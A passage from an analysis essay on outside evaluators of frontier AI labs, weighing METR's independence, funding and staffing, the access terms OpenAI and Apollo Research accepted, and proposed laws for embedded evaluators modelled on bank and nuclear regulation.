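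The financial objection has two parts. METR refuses cash from AI labs but accepts free tokens, the labs' main product. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof that the money was always meant for METR. The social ties seem more worrying than this chain of grants, because a grant may run out, but the field is so small that most people qualified to examine a frontier lab know somebody who works at one.

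METR has mainly responded to such concerns by disclosing conflicts of interest. In its November assessment, it reported that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Federal law imposes a cooling-off period on some senior bank examiners, who cannot work for a bank for a year after they stop supervising it. OpenAI's protocols for its new programme include both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These precautions are sensible and easy to adopt, especially when the host can pay many times what a nonprofit does.

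Gyges is right about staffing. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The 110 examiners at JPMorgan still missed the trades that mattered. Two and a half people can't monitor a whole company, though they can investigate one question they have chosen carefully.

Gyges's comparison with banks is too generous to the regulators. Bank examiners can refer a case to prosecutors but can't send anybody to prison themselves, and the New York Fed's experience shows that people with legal authority may decline to use it. METR has also been more critical than Gyges predicted. It called the company's evidence inadequate in May, criticised the company's wording in November and drew attention to the redactions, while noting that such criticism could lead companies to deny it access in future. But it agreed each time that the risk was low. That doesn't show whether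 METR was captured, because a captured evaluator would have agreed and so would an honest one if the risk really was low.

OpenAI's critics object more to the terms of the evaluators' work than to the evaluators themselves. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October feared that it might end or restrict its work with METR. It has not ended that work, but it limits what evaluators may see and whom they may talk to, so the researchers' fear of restrictions looks reasonable.

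Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company is giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That is probably true, and no outsider had such access a year ago. Apollo Research's position is awkward for a different reason, which is that it accepted much less access than it had called for two months earlier. In September it had argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures and habits as much as on the model.

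Apollo may well have been right to accept the terms. An evaluator who holds out for perfect terms learns nothing, and the company can invite someone less demanding. But each organisation that accepts weak terms makes it harder for the next one to refuse them, and lets the host take credit for having outside evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but insists that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together. If all four organisations had refused to start without, say, the right to approach any employee, OpenAI would have had trouble replacing them with groups of similar standing.

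Better access also doesn't guarantee better work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise in the particular system, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. For example, a second evaluator could competently analyse the same scores that produced METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 and reach a very different number.

### Evaluators in law

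In November Amodei proposed legislation that would answer some of these objections. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be writing the rules for their own industry. That is a reasonable concern when a chief executive drafts the rules, though a waiting period would slow Anthropic down too.

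The main benefit of such a law would be to stop labs from removing their evaluators. It could also settle smaller matters that evaluators now have to negotiate. A rule like the one for nuclear plants would let them approach any employee without notice. A compulsory fee, like the one banks pay, would fund them without letting each company choose whom to hire. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

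One drawback of a law modelled closely on banking would be secrecy. Bank examiners see nearly everything, but their ratings and most of their findings are confidential, so depositors rarely learn what an examiner thought of their bank. METR has no power over Anthropic, but it could tell the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. If evaluators become officials, they will need the right to keep publishing, or the public may know less about the labs than it does now.
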